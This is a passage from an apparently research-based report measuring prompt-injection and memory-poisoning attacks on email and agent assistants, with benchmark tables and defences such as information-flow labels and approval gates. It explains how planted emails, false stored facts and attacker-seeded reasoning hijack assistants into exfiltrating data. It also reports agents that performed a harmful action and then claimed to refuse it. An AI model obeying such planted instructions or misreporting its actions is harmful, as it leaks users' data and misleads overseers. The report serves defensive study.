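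These figures are consistent with each other because they were calculated differently. The competition's 0.5% includes beginners' attempts and every failed draft of an attack that later worked. The 2.5% excludes attacks that never worked on anything. In the browser test, Anthropic allowed the attacker 100 attempts in each environment but divided the successes by the number of attacks, so the 8.0% is not the chance that an attacker gets through after 100 attempts.

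The measured success rate can depend as much on the choice of denominator as on the choice of model. Participants in the competition could try an attack, read the reply and submit the attack for judging only if it looked promising. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks submitted.

The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a larger Gray Swan competition from 2025, in which more than 62,000 of 1.8 million attacks succeeded. That is about 3.4%, but the article gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which must use a different denominator. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, so a combined figure would understate the risk from outsiders who control what the assistant reads.

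### What the attacker knows and learns

The attackers in the 2026 competition could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. They could also see which tools the assistant had already used, though not the tools' full definitions. A stranger writing to the fictional assistant's user would normally have to guess all of this, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn.

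A more skilled attacker could exceed the competition's success rates. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections by trying one, observing the response and revising it. On a replica of the competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it attempted against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded in a small share of the same set. The figure comes from OpenAI and counts scenarios instead of attempts, so it isn't directly comparable to the competition's rates, but it does show that the participants had not found every attack that works.

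Participants also had the advantage of seeing the assistant's reply after each attempt, which an outside author usually cannot see. If anyone can open an account, however, an attacker can get similar feedback by connecting their own mailbox to the same product and sending it drafts until one works. The attacker then sends only the working version to the victim, so the victim's assistant receives none of the failed attempts. An attacker could also use this method to search for text that the assistant will save to memory.

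The competition's 0.5% success rate would be a poor estimate of that attacker's chances. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The reruns used exactly the same conversation, which a real attacker could not arrange, but an email the attacker has already tested probably still has a much better chance than the average competition attempt.

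The organisers asked the companies to switch off any filters around the models, so the rates do not reflect the protection that a finished product may have. A filter could lower the rates, but a fair test would let attackers practise against the filter as well, because their success also depends on how well they know the defence.

A low failure rate can be misleading when a developer tests a model with attacks from the same source it used in training. OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic figures in which the same model failed 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts on a benchmark of indirect injection. The gap has more than one cause, since the tests differ in the type of attack and the number of attempts, but the lower figure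 comes from attacks much like those OpenAI had prepared the model for.

Even a very large set of training attacks may contain few distinct techniques. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each set, then tested both versions with three attacks absent from the training. At worst, the version trained on the larger set failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed on 11. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger set also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tested.

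### What counts as success

Searching for an exact piece of text is a strict and easily checked way to score an attack. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) puts a marker in a document, in another customer's record or in the output of a tool. The attack succeeds if the model repeats the marker or names a forbidden action, so scoring doesn't depend on a second model's judgement.

Each attack has a harmless counterpart with the same user request. Alpay and Alpay subtract the marker's rate of appearance in the harmless version from its rate in the attack, so that accidental matches don't count as hijacks. They also score whether the model completes the harmless task, because an assistant that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly secure.

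They tested two small models with no defence and with five different defences, using 48 attacks in each condition. With no defence, 18 attacks succeeded. Labelling the untrusted text as data and enclosing it in boundary markers did not help overall, since 21 attacks succeeded. It reduced forbidden actions but increased leaks of the other customer's secret from three to nine out of 16. No attacks succeeded against a combination of filters and permission checks.

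The zero result is limited evidence for the combined defence, which removed every marker before the text reached the model, because the test counted only markers and forbidden actions. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a paraphrased secret would not have counted, and they did not test attackers who adapt. Their most useful idea is to record separately whether the forbidden text was still in the context window. This distinguishes a model that resisted an instruction from one that never received it.

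In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) inspect the simulated environment after the attack, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment went through. They found that some assistants carried out a harmful action and then refused it in the reply. A judge that read only the reply would have recorded a safe refusal. For an assistant that can send email, the outbox is better evidence of what it did than its own account.

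A test should also measure whether the assistant still completes the user's task under attack. Help Net Security gives the example of PromptGuard, a tool that discards any email or document it flags as suspicious. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than a rival defence, but the assistant completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time. An outsider who only wants to stop the assistant from working could count that as a success.

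### At least one success in several attempts

Suppose that each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The probability that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

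At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 100 attempts give about a 39% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, ten attempts give about 59%. So a low rate can still matter for an assistant that reads a lot of email. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, makes a similar point about 0.5%, since a deployed assistant may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But only hostile inputs count as attempts, and most email is not hostile.

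CAISI's tests show that the formula can overestimate an attacker's success over repeated attempts. Its staff chose five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and found an average success rate of 57%. They then tried each attack 25 times, and the average rose to 80%. If the attempts had been independent with a 57% chance each, the formula would have given about 97% after four attempts and almost 100% after 25.

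A likely explanation is that the average combined easy cases with cases where repeating the attack helped little. In a hypothetical set of five tasks, if four each succeeded 71% of the time and the fifth never did, the average would be 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25, and further attempts would not raise it. CAISI says only that some tasks succeeded much more often than others.

If each case has its own fixed probability, the correct calculation applies the formula to each case and then averages the results. Putting the average probability into the formula instead overstates the result whenever *k* is more than one and the cases differ, and otherwise makes no difference. Later results fit the same pattern. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Schneier quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

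| Test | One attempt | More attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
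| Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula's estimate is fairly close for 10 or 15 attempts but much too high for 100 or more, because by then the easy cases have already failed and most of the remaining ones resist attack.

The formula can also give too low an estimate because it leaves out learning. An attacker who adjusts each attempt based on the last may be more likely to succeed on the tenth than on the first. In the competition, successes against several models began to accumulate faster after thousands of attempts, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and were reusing it.

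Successes in the competition grew roughly in line with attempts, and Dziemian saw no sign of a plateau. A single attacker might not keep succeeding at a steady rate, though, because the total combines trial and error by hundreds of people, the 50 most active of whom accounted for about 88% of the activity. The organisers removed exact duplicates but not rewordings, so one discovery could count as many successes. A deployer therefore cannot use the 0.5% in the formula to predict what a single sender would achieve with 100 emails.

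### Results from late 2026

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that reports how often attackers succeed within 15 attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that these were 15 different attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3%, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5% and Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3%.

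This makes the attempt budget (the number of tries a test allows) different in kind from CAISI's 25 attempts. Repeating one attack, as CAISI did, shows how much a model's response varies by chance. Fifteen different attacks also show whether the model has a weakness that some of them exploit. Neither procedure lets the attacker rewrite an attack after it fails.

Help Net Security's November report describes a test of small models trained with a system called PIPETTE, which rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and teaches the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries broke up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model,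 so the 10% figure applies to tasks known to be vulnerable, not to ordinary use.

Some developers now report no successful attacks in particular settings. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. This is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser assistant encounters, zero failures in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A new style of attack could also fall outside the sample, as CAISI's did in 2025.

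### Using a ranking when permissions differ

CAISI thinks comparisons like these can help users understand the risks of models they might adopt. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments. Both positions are reasonable, because the order of the models is more likely than the exact rates to hold in another test. For example, the Claude models remained among the most robust when the researchers reran the successful attacks. A difference as large as that between 2.3% and 94.3% is also unlikely to disappear under slightly different conditions, but the order of two models at 2.3% and 2.5% could easily reverse.

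However, rankings go out of date quickly. A Google model had the worst rate in the competition paper of March 2026, and another had the best in the December tracker. Developers also report results that can't be ranked against each other. VentureBeat compares OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 against known attacks with Anthropic's reported 31.5% success rate for an adaptive attacker in a browser. A higher number is better for the robustness score but worse for the success rate, and the attackers were not comparable.

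The models' ranking can also change with the setting. In the competition, most models were weakest in the scenarios with tools, but Opus 4.5 was weakest when it operated a computer. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but 200 attempts through a graphical interface usually included at least one success.

A ranking of models by how well they resist attacks from users may be a poor guide to how well they resist text written by outsiders. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models in which the attacker was the user. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but best against attacks spread over a conversation. Switching on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of those longer attacks. A deployer therefore has to check that a published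 test matches the product's configuration and the kind of attacker it faces.

Even a model ranking that fits the setting does not account for the product's permissions. CAISI's average success rate of 57% gave the same weight to sending a harmless email as to stealing a user's files. File theft succeeded less often than the average but would do far more damage, while running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and serious. A product that cannot run programs is not exposed to that last attack, however its model ranks.

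The fictional assistant can read a whole mailbox and write to anyone. Its makers could switch to a model that obeys injected instructions half as often, but a successful attack would still do as much harm as before. They could instead keep the model and limit sending to existing contacts. The model might be just as easy to fool, but a stranger could no longer have files sent directly to a new address. The makers can't tell from the overall ranking which change would help more. They would need results for scenarios that involve reading and sending email, with a limit on attempts based on how many messages one sender can get the assistant to read. An average over all kinds of work could understate their risk, since Chen and colleagues found that assistants were more vulnerable in email, messaging and calendar applications than in financial ones.

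## An instruction stored in one session and acted on in another

Tests of indirect prompt injection usually end with the conversation in which the assistant reads the attacker's text, but an assistant with saved memory may act on that text weeks later.

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, measured this kind of attack on a simulated email assistant. In their example, a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward any message in which the user discusses tax. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, it stores the instruction in memory without any visible sign. Many ordinary sessions later, the user asks for help with a tax return and mentions their income, and the assistant emails that message to the stranger.

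### What the attacker needs and knows

The attack requires that the product have persistent memory that it fills automatically from conversations, a tool that reads untrusted content, and a tool that sends data out. The fictional assistant has all three.

The attacker is an outside author who can email the user but has no access to the memory store, the assistant's code or the user's own messages. The attacker knows the system prompt, the memory design and the tools, but not the model's weights. Das and colleagues argue that a real attacker could practise on a copy of a public product. The only feedback from the victim's assistant is the stolen data, if it arrives.

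A test confined to one session would miss the attack. In the session where the assistant reads the email, it may write an accurate summary and send nothing, so a tester looking for harmful actions would conclude that the attack had failed. The later session begins with a harmless question from the user, and if the tester starts it with an empty memory, the model has no instruction to follow. The tester has to keep the memory from the first session and continue until the user raises the subject that triggers the instruction.

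Storage can also give the attacker's text more authority. When the assistant reads the inbox, the email reaches the model as tool output, which many defences focus on. Once the text is in memory, the product adds it to the system prompt in later sessions, and models give the system prompt a lot of weight. A model might therefore ignore an instruction in an email but follow the same instruction when it comes from memory.

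### Four memory designs

The benchmark tests four ways of remembering, one at a time.

With an explicit list, the model calls a tool to add an entry, normally when the user asks it to remember something. The product then puts the whole list into the system prompt at every turn. This design is closest to the fictional assistant's saved memory, although that assistant can also write notes without being asked.

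In the extracted-facts design, a second model reduces each turn of the conversation to short facts and reconciles them with those already stored. The product supplies the chat model with the ten most relevant facts at each turn. For this design, Das and colleagues used Mem0, a widely adopted open-source package.

A retrieval index holds the conversations themselves, cut into passages of 512 characters. The product searches it with the user's current message and adds the eight closest passages to the context window.

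The last design, a sliding context window, has no separate store. The product keeps all history in the context window until the window is full, then drops the oldest text. An attacker's instruction should last only until it drops out, which evidently had not happened after 100 harmless sessions in most runs.

### How the benchmark measures success

The five sensitive topics are finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity. For each combination of topic, memory design and defence, software searched adaptively for an effective attack email. In each round, a language model wrote eight variants, and the software tried them on a training case and scored the results. The search stopped after a perfect score or 40 rounds.

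The researchers then tried the best email on four cases that the search had not used, with different wording and personal details, and ran each case with three random seeds. Each reported rate combines 60 runs. An attack counted as successful only if all the personal information in the user's message appeared in an email to the attacker.

For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without a defence, the attack's success rate was already high when the sensitive question came straight after the poisoned session, and it did not decline steadily as the number of harmless sessions rose to 100. The exact rates are less certain than one might expect from 60 runs, so small differences between designs mean little. When the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions in 20 further trials, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points for the retrieval index and 33 for the sliding window.

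### Stopping the attack at writing, retrieval or sending

The instruction has to get into memory, return to the context window in a sensitive session, and cause the assistant to send something. Blocking any one of these steps stops the attack.

Two of the defences act when the product writes to memory. One stores only the user's messages, leaving out the assistant's replies and tool output. This doesn't work for the explicit list, because the model writes those entries itself and an injected instruction could make it add one. The other defence stops all memory writes for the rest of a session once the assistant has read untrusted content.

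Limiting each stored entry to 80 characters is meant to disrupt retrieval by putting the condition ("when the user mentions tax") and the action ("forward the message") in separate entries, so that a search finds only one of them. The remaining defence, an information-flow policy, lets the product store and retrieve the text but blocks it from sending the message.

The table gives the attack success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions.

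| Defence | Explicit list | Extracted facts | Retrieval index | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Store only the user's messages | Not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| No writes after untrusted reading | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 80-character limit | 85% | 20% | 30% | Not applicable |
| Information-flow policy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The length limit made no difference to the explicit list, probably because the model receives the whole list every time, so separating the parts of an instruction achieves little. An attacker can also write a shorter instruction, and the search had the chance to find one.

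The few successes against the write defences are harder to explain, because the attacker's text should never have entered memory. Attacks on Gemini also succeeded 5% of the time with no memory, so some attacks may have worked another way, such as by the assistant rereading the malicious email in the later session.

The memory designs ranked differently on OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 15% of the time on the explicit list, 85% on extracted facts, 80% on the retrieval index and 60% on the sliding window. The explicit list looks much safer on this model than on Gemini, so a developer can't choose a memory design by its attack success rate on a different model.

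### How information-flow labels work

An information-flow policy tracks where data came from and restricts what the product may do with it. This one has two labels, untainted and tainted. Every session starts untainted, and four rules then apply:

1. A session becomes tainted when the assistant uses a tool that reads untrusted content, or when it retrieves a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
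3. Each new memory entry permanently takes the label that the session has at that moment.
4. The product blocks every tool that sends data out while the session is tainted.

In the tax example, reading the stranger's email taints the first session, and the instruction is labeled as tainted when it goes into memory. The later session begins untainted, but retrieving the instruction taints it. If the model then tries to email the user's income to the stranger, the product refuses to run the tool.

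The proof assumes that the attack succeeds and derives a contradiction. If the assistant sent the email in the later session, that session must have been untainted under rule 4. But the instruction had to be in the context window to cause the email. It came from a session that had read untrusted content, so its stored entry was tainted under the first three rules, and retrieving it tainted the later session too, which contradicts rule 4's requirement. The argument doesn't depend on how persuasive the instruction is or how well the model resists it.

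The proof depends on complete labels. Das and colleagues exclude the case in which an agent copies tainted content into an entry that the product labels untainted. They also exclude covert channels through tool arguments. A web search, for example, sends data out in its query, though it might look like a tool that only reads. The developer has to identify every tool that can send data out before the fourth rule can protect the user.

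The guarantee also covers only sending. Suppose a supplier's email has left a false bank account number in memory. The policy would stop the assistant from emailing the number to the accounts department, but the assistant could still show it to the user, who might then pay the wrong person.

An explicit list enters every session in full, so under the rules a single tainted entry would taint every later session until someone deleted the entry. A stranger whose email led to even a harmless note could then stop the assistant from sending any mail. The product could let the user approve messages by hand, but safety would then depend partly on what the user notices.

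### What an average score can hide

To measure how much each defence impairs the assistant's ordinary work, Das and colleagues gave it seven kinds of harmless task. One requires the assistant to recall a fact that the user supplied in an earlier session, and another requires it to recall its own earlier suggestions. Others combine reading the inbox, replying and using memory. They report the arithmetic and harmonic means of the seven success rates.

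For *n* scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the two means are:

Arithmetic mean = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

Harmonic mean = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + … + 1/*x*ₙ)

The harmonic mean approaches zero when any single score does, and by convention it is zero if any score is zero. An assistant that always completes five of seven kinds of task and never completes the other two has an arithmetic mean of 71% but a harmonic mean of zero. The results for Gemini with a retrieval index include a nearly identical case.

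| Defence | Attack success | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| No writes after untrusted reading | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| 80-character limit | 30% | 89% | 88% |
| Information-flow policy | 0% | 71% | 0% |

Two defences both score 71% and zero, but they break different tasks. If the product stops writing to storage after the assistant reads mail, the user can't ask next week about something from that session. Under the information-flow policy, the assistant can remember it but can't read an email and then reply to it. Losing replies would be serious for the fictional assistant, since answering mail is one of its main uses, though someone who only wants summaries might not notice.

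Storing only the user's messages harms performance on fewer tasks. With the retrieval index, Gemini's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%, but performance on most other tasks held up. With extracted facts, performance on two kinds of task that involved replying to email improved by 42 percentage points, apparently because the assistant's old replies had been cluttering the memory.

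A harmonic mean of zero can come from the memory design rather than the defence. Gemini with a sliding window and no defence had an arithmetic mean of 86% and a harmonic mean of zero, which is what six perfect scores and one complete failure would give. The failure was probably on the task that requires a fact from about a million tokens earlier, which the window may have dropped by then. Each defence should therefore be compared with the same memory design without a defence. How much each task matters depends on the deployment.

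### Storing an instruction and obeying it

The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the stolen data reaches the attacker. A failed attack could mean that the assistant never stored the instruction, or that it stored the instruction but did not act on it that time. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) scored storing and acting separately for 29 model endpoints, which are models as providers serve them to other software.

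The attacker in this study has planted documents in a collection that a company's assistant searches. One is a fake compliance notice requiring that all outgoing email also go to an external auditor, whose address belongs to the attacker. In the first session, the user asks the assistant to find compliance rules and save them. Two harmless sessions follow, and then the user asks the assistant to draft a project update. The researcher recorded whether the assistant called its memory tool, whether the stored text contained the attacker's address, and whether the assistant later emailed that address.

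These conditions make storage easier than in Trojan Hippo Bench, because the user asks for it and the search normally returns every document, but the attack is fixed, not adjusted for each model. Seven endpoints sent email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 others did so less often. The remaining 11 never did, for different reasons.

GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash often called the memory tool without storing the attacker's address, so a test that counted only the calls would have recorded these as successful injections. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 never saved anything, and three other Claude models included the address only in security warnings. For Opus 5, a content filter ended the session before the model could decide what to save, so its result of zero isn't evidence of what it would have saved.

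Three other endpoints stored the address in most runs but never sent anything to it. The final request originally asked only for a draft and gave the assistant no news to put in it, so these models almost never sent any email. Leong then changed the request to supply the news and ask the assistant to send the message to the project team, and the endpoints no longer appeared resistant.

| Endpoint | Stored the address, original test | Emailed the attacker when asked for a draft | Emailed the attacker when asked to send |
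|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1, for comparison | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

The follow-up changed both the content and the request, so it can't show which change mattered. It does show that the original results of zero could not be relied on to hold for the next task. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5, the wording in memory also seems to matter. They emailed the attacker in 11 of the 17 follow-up runs where the stored text was a plain forwarding instruction, and in none of the 23 where it was a warning, called for verification or omitted the address.

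The user's request may also explain why the same model can look safe in one study and unsafe in another. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran Trojan Hippo attacks on GPT-5.4 without a defence. They succeeded 20% of the time with the retrieval index and sliding window, and never with the other two memory designs. In those attacks, the user asks for advice and the assistant has to start an email that nobody requested. In Leong's follow-up, the user already wants an email and the assistant only has to add a recipient. Adding a recipient departs less from the user's task, although the payloads and the rest of the set-up also differed.

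Two other tests in Leong's work recorded no successful attacks because the tests were faulty. An early screening of 21 models found no successes in 210 runs, but the document collection was empty, so the models had never received the attack. Later, a bug made the memory tool discard the attacker's rule. GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten runs without it.

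The study also tested defences on nine models with downloadable weights. Filters on the user's message had no effect, since the attack came from a document. Security rules in the system prompt did not protect any of the seven models whose results the researcher could reproduce. Removing the tool that recalls a stored value stopped the attack on all seven.

But that last defence failed for three models on Amazon's hosting service, which searched the documents again and found the original instruction. They emailed the attacker in 39, 22 and 13 of 40 runs. The fictional assistant would have the same weakness if its makers protected only its saved memory, because the attacker's email would still be in the mailbox. Deleting the forwarding rule from memory might also leave the attacker's address in another entry, since four of the nine models usually saved the malicious content in more than one.

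### A false fact that needs no instruction

An attacker can store a false fact instead of a command. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter, in which an email might claim that a colleague has a new address. The assistant remembers the address, and when the user later asks it to message that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker while appearing to do what the user wanted.

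Attackers in GhostWriter's threat model cannot access the assistant or its memory directly, and don't know how the memory system works internally. Some are outsiders with only public information about the user. Others are employees, contractors or suppliers, who know the names of colleagues and projects and can write more convincing emails.

Across five memory-based agents and four language models, the malicious content survived in stored memory after about 98% of injections. About 60% of attacks reached activation, where a later harmless request retrieves the memory, which then changes the assistant's behaviour. If the 60% counts only attacks that were stored, the success rate across both stages is only slightly lower, at about 59%.

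The large gap between the stages means that getting text into memory was not the attacker's main obstacle. Torres and colleagues say this is because agents tend to keep every interaction. Their imagined office assistant also watches the inbox and processes new mail by itself, so it handles the attacker's message without the user asking. The assistant would be less exposed if it saved notes only from mail the user had asked it to read, though the user might well ask it to read everything.

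A false address is hard for content filters to catch because a genuine change of address looks much the same. A false address would also often fit within 80 characters. Under the information-flow policy, any memory from an email would taint the later session and block sending, regardless of the memory's content. This would also block a message to a colleague who really had moved.

Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry, which combines one of three increasingly strict policies for saving memories with an optional check on retrieved ones. They report that it greatly reduces GhostWriter's success with little loss of usefulness. A policy that considers where a claim came from should work better against a false address than one that only looks for suspicious commands, because the email supplying the address may contain no such commands.

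### Approving each use of a stored value

Jiang and colleagues try to keep the benefits of memory without blocking every message that depends on it. In their system, PerMIT, a protected model plans the work and chooses tools, while a separate model with no tools searches the untrusted memory. The protected model receives a reference to the search result, but not its text. PerMIT resembles nccdavid's arrangement of two models and a placeholder, but adds a way to release the text.

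Suppose a user asks the assistant to email a dentist's phone number to their sister. The number is in the assistant's memory from a web page it read earlier, which also contained an instruction to forward the user's files. The protected model prepares an email to the address the user typed and puts a reference to the stored text in the body. Before the email goes out, a confirmation gate displays the exact text behind the reference, along with its source and the user's request. A person or another language model can then accept the text if it is the phone number or reject it if it is the planted instruction.

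Two theorems describe what this achieves. Action Integrity states that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed exactly or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs with the same starting point, user input and random choices, but different untrusted memories. If everything displayed at the gate and every decision there are the same in both runs, the protected model behaves the same way:

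DT(*ρ*₁) = DT(*ρ*₂) ⟹ Beh(*ρ*₁) = Beh(*ρ*₂)

Here *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the two runs, DT is the full record of the display and decisions, and Beh is the protected model's sequence of operations, tool calls and replies. Untrusted text can therefore influence the model only through something the gate has displayed. The researchers checked the single-user theorems with Lean 4, software that verifies each step of a formal proof.

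A checked proof shows that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the product meets those assumptions. Jiang and colleagues found an example when they ran Trojan Hippo Bench's information-flow policy on the GLM-5 model. Attacks succeeded in two of 20 cases with the explicit list and two of 20 with extracted facts. The email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program but not in the part that controlled sending, so the code broke the theorem's first rule even though the theorem was still correct.

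This gap may also explain why Gemini's original utility score with the retrieval index was 71%, higher than the policy should have allowed. Three of the seven kinds of task involve both reading the inbox and sending a reply, so the policy should have blocked all three and limited the average to 57%. An email search may have left sending available in one of these tasks, or the benchmark may have counted that task as complete without a sent email.

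In PerMIT's own tests, no Trojan Hippo attack succeeded on any of the four main models when the assistant's model made the decisions at the gate. The harmonic means ranged from 79% to 90%. The gate also rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests, and with a small separate model making the decisions, the range was 8% to 32%. A developer would need to test the particular combination before relying on it.

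Even with a gate that accepted everything, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, so part of the protection comes from keeping the text away from the planning model. If each 0% result rests on 20 cases, as the policy results did, it is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers leave open how well the gate would work against attackers who keep revising their text to fool the model that checks it.

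Under the theorems, an approved value counts as authorised even if it is false. The gate would show GhostWriter's false address in full, with a note that it came from an email, and a careful user might check with the colleague before accepting it. But PerMIT's approvals apply to a value and a tool, and are not limited to one task or period. A user who accepted the address once would have authorised the assistant to use it in later emails without asking again.

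## Who can write to an assistant's memory: ordinary users and promotional links

An attacker's text can reach an assistant's memory through a stranger's email, through an account holder's own chats, or through a company's promotional link that the user clicks. Researchers have measured attacks by account holders in detail, but only in the laboratory. Companies already use promotional links, but there is little public evidence of how often they work.

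### One user's questions and another user's answers

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can corrupt the answers that other users receive. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker only asks questions and reads the replies, and needs no direct access to the memory store or to anyone else's messages.

MINJA targets assistants that learn from past cases by saving the questions they answer along with their reasoning. When a similar question arrives, the product retrieves the closest saved records and adds them to the context window as worked examples. Models tend to imitate examples, so a record with false reasoning can lead to the same error in a new answer.

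In one test, the attacker wants a health-record assistant to return a different patient's data when someone asks about a chosen patient. The attacker asks ordinary questions about the chosen patient but adds a false claim that connects the two patients' records. The assistant repeats the claim in its reasoning, which the product saves to memory with the question. The attacker then asks more questions, each including less of the claim, and the assistant fills in the rest from earlier memory entries. Eventually the saved question looks normal and only the reasoning is false. The product retrieves memory entries by comparing questions, so it is more likely to retrieve one with a normal-looking question when another user asks about the chosen patient.

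Dong and colleagues tested assistants for health records, online shopping and general questions. In each setting they chose nine pairs, such as two patients or two products, and tried to make the assistant substitute one for the other. For each pair they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones, then asked new questions as the victim. They counted an injection as successful if the assistant produced the malicious reasoning for an attack query, and the attack as successful if that reasoning also appeared in an answer to the victim.

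| Assistant | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records (MIMIC-III data) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records (eICU data) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| General questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| General questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Injection success was over 95% in all six settings. Attack success averaged 76.8% but was below 70% in three of them. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by ten percentage points in the general-question tests but by less than two in the health and shopping tests, where an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

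The shopping assistant saved a record only if the user was satisfied with the result. That check gives little protection when the user who approves the record is the attacker.

### The condition that memory is shared

MINJA depends on all users' requests drawing on one memory, an assumption Dong and colleagues state openly. They say this design is common in agent frameworks because an assistant performs better with records from many kinds of use. A hospital might choose it so that the assistant can use one doctor's question to help answer another's.

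Their example from a consumer product is less convincing. They cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as a way for users to share saved memories. The name suggests that the setting concerns training rather than putting one person's notes into another person's context window. In May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison had to repeat an experiment because ChatGPT could tell where he was from his own previous chats, which is consistent with the product building a separate memory for each user.

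If each user had a separate memory, a MINJA attacker would corrupt only their own answers. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could still hijack an account, which is far easier than getting the access a system's designer has. That is true, but someone who has taken over the victim's account can usually save a false memory directly, without MINJA.

### A store that already has records in it

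The shopping and general-question assistants in the MINJA tests started with empty memories, and the health assistant started with four records. In a further test, Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100. Attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the MIMIC-III data but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the eICU data, and it hardly changed in the shopping test. The researchers suggest that questions in the MIMIC-III data are short and similar across patients, which makes the malicious records harder to retrieve.

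Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, examined the starting contents of memory more closely. They attacked a health-record assistant running on two small models, using one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false claim. In the baseline, memory was empty, the attacker sent two queries and the product retrieved up to three records for each question. They then added six legitimate records before the attack, consisting of four general health questions and two correctly answered questions about the victim patient.

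| Starting memory | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
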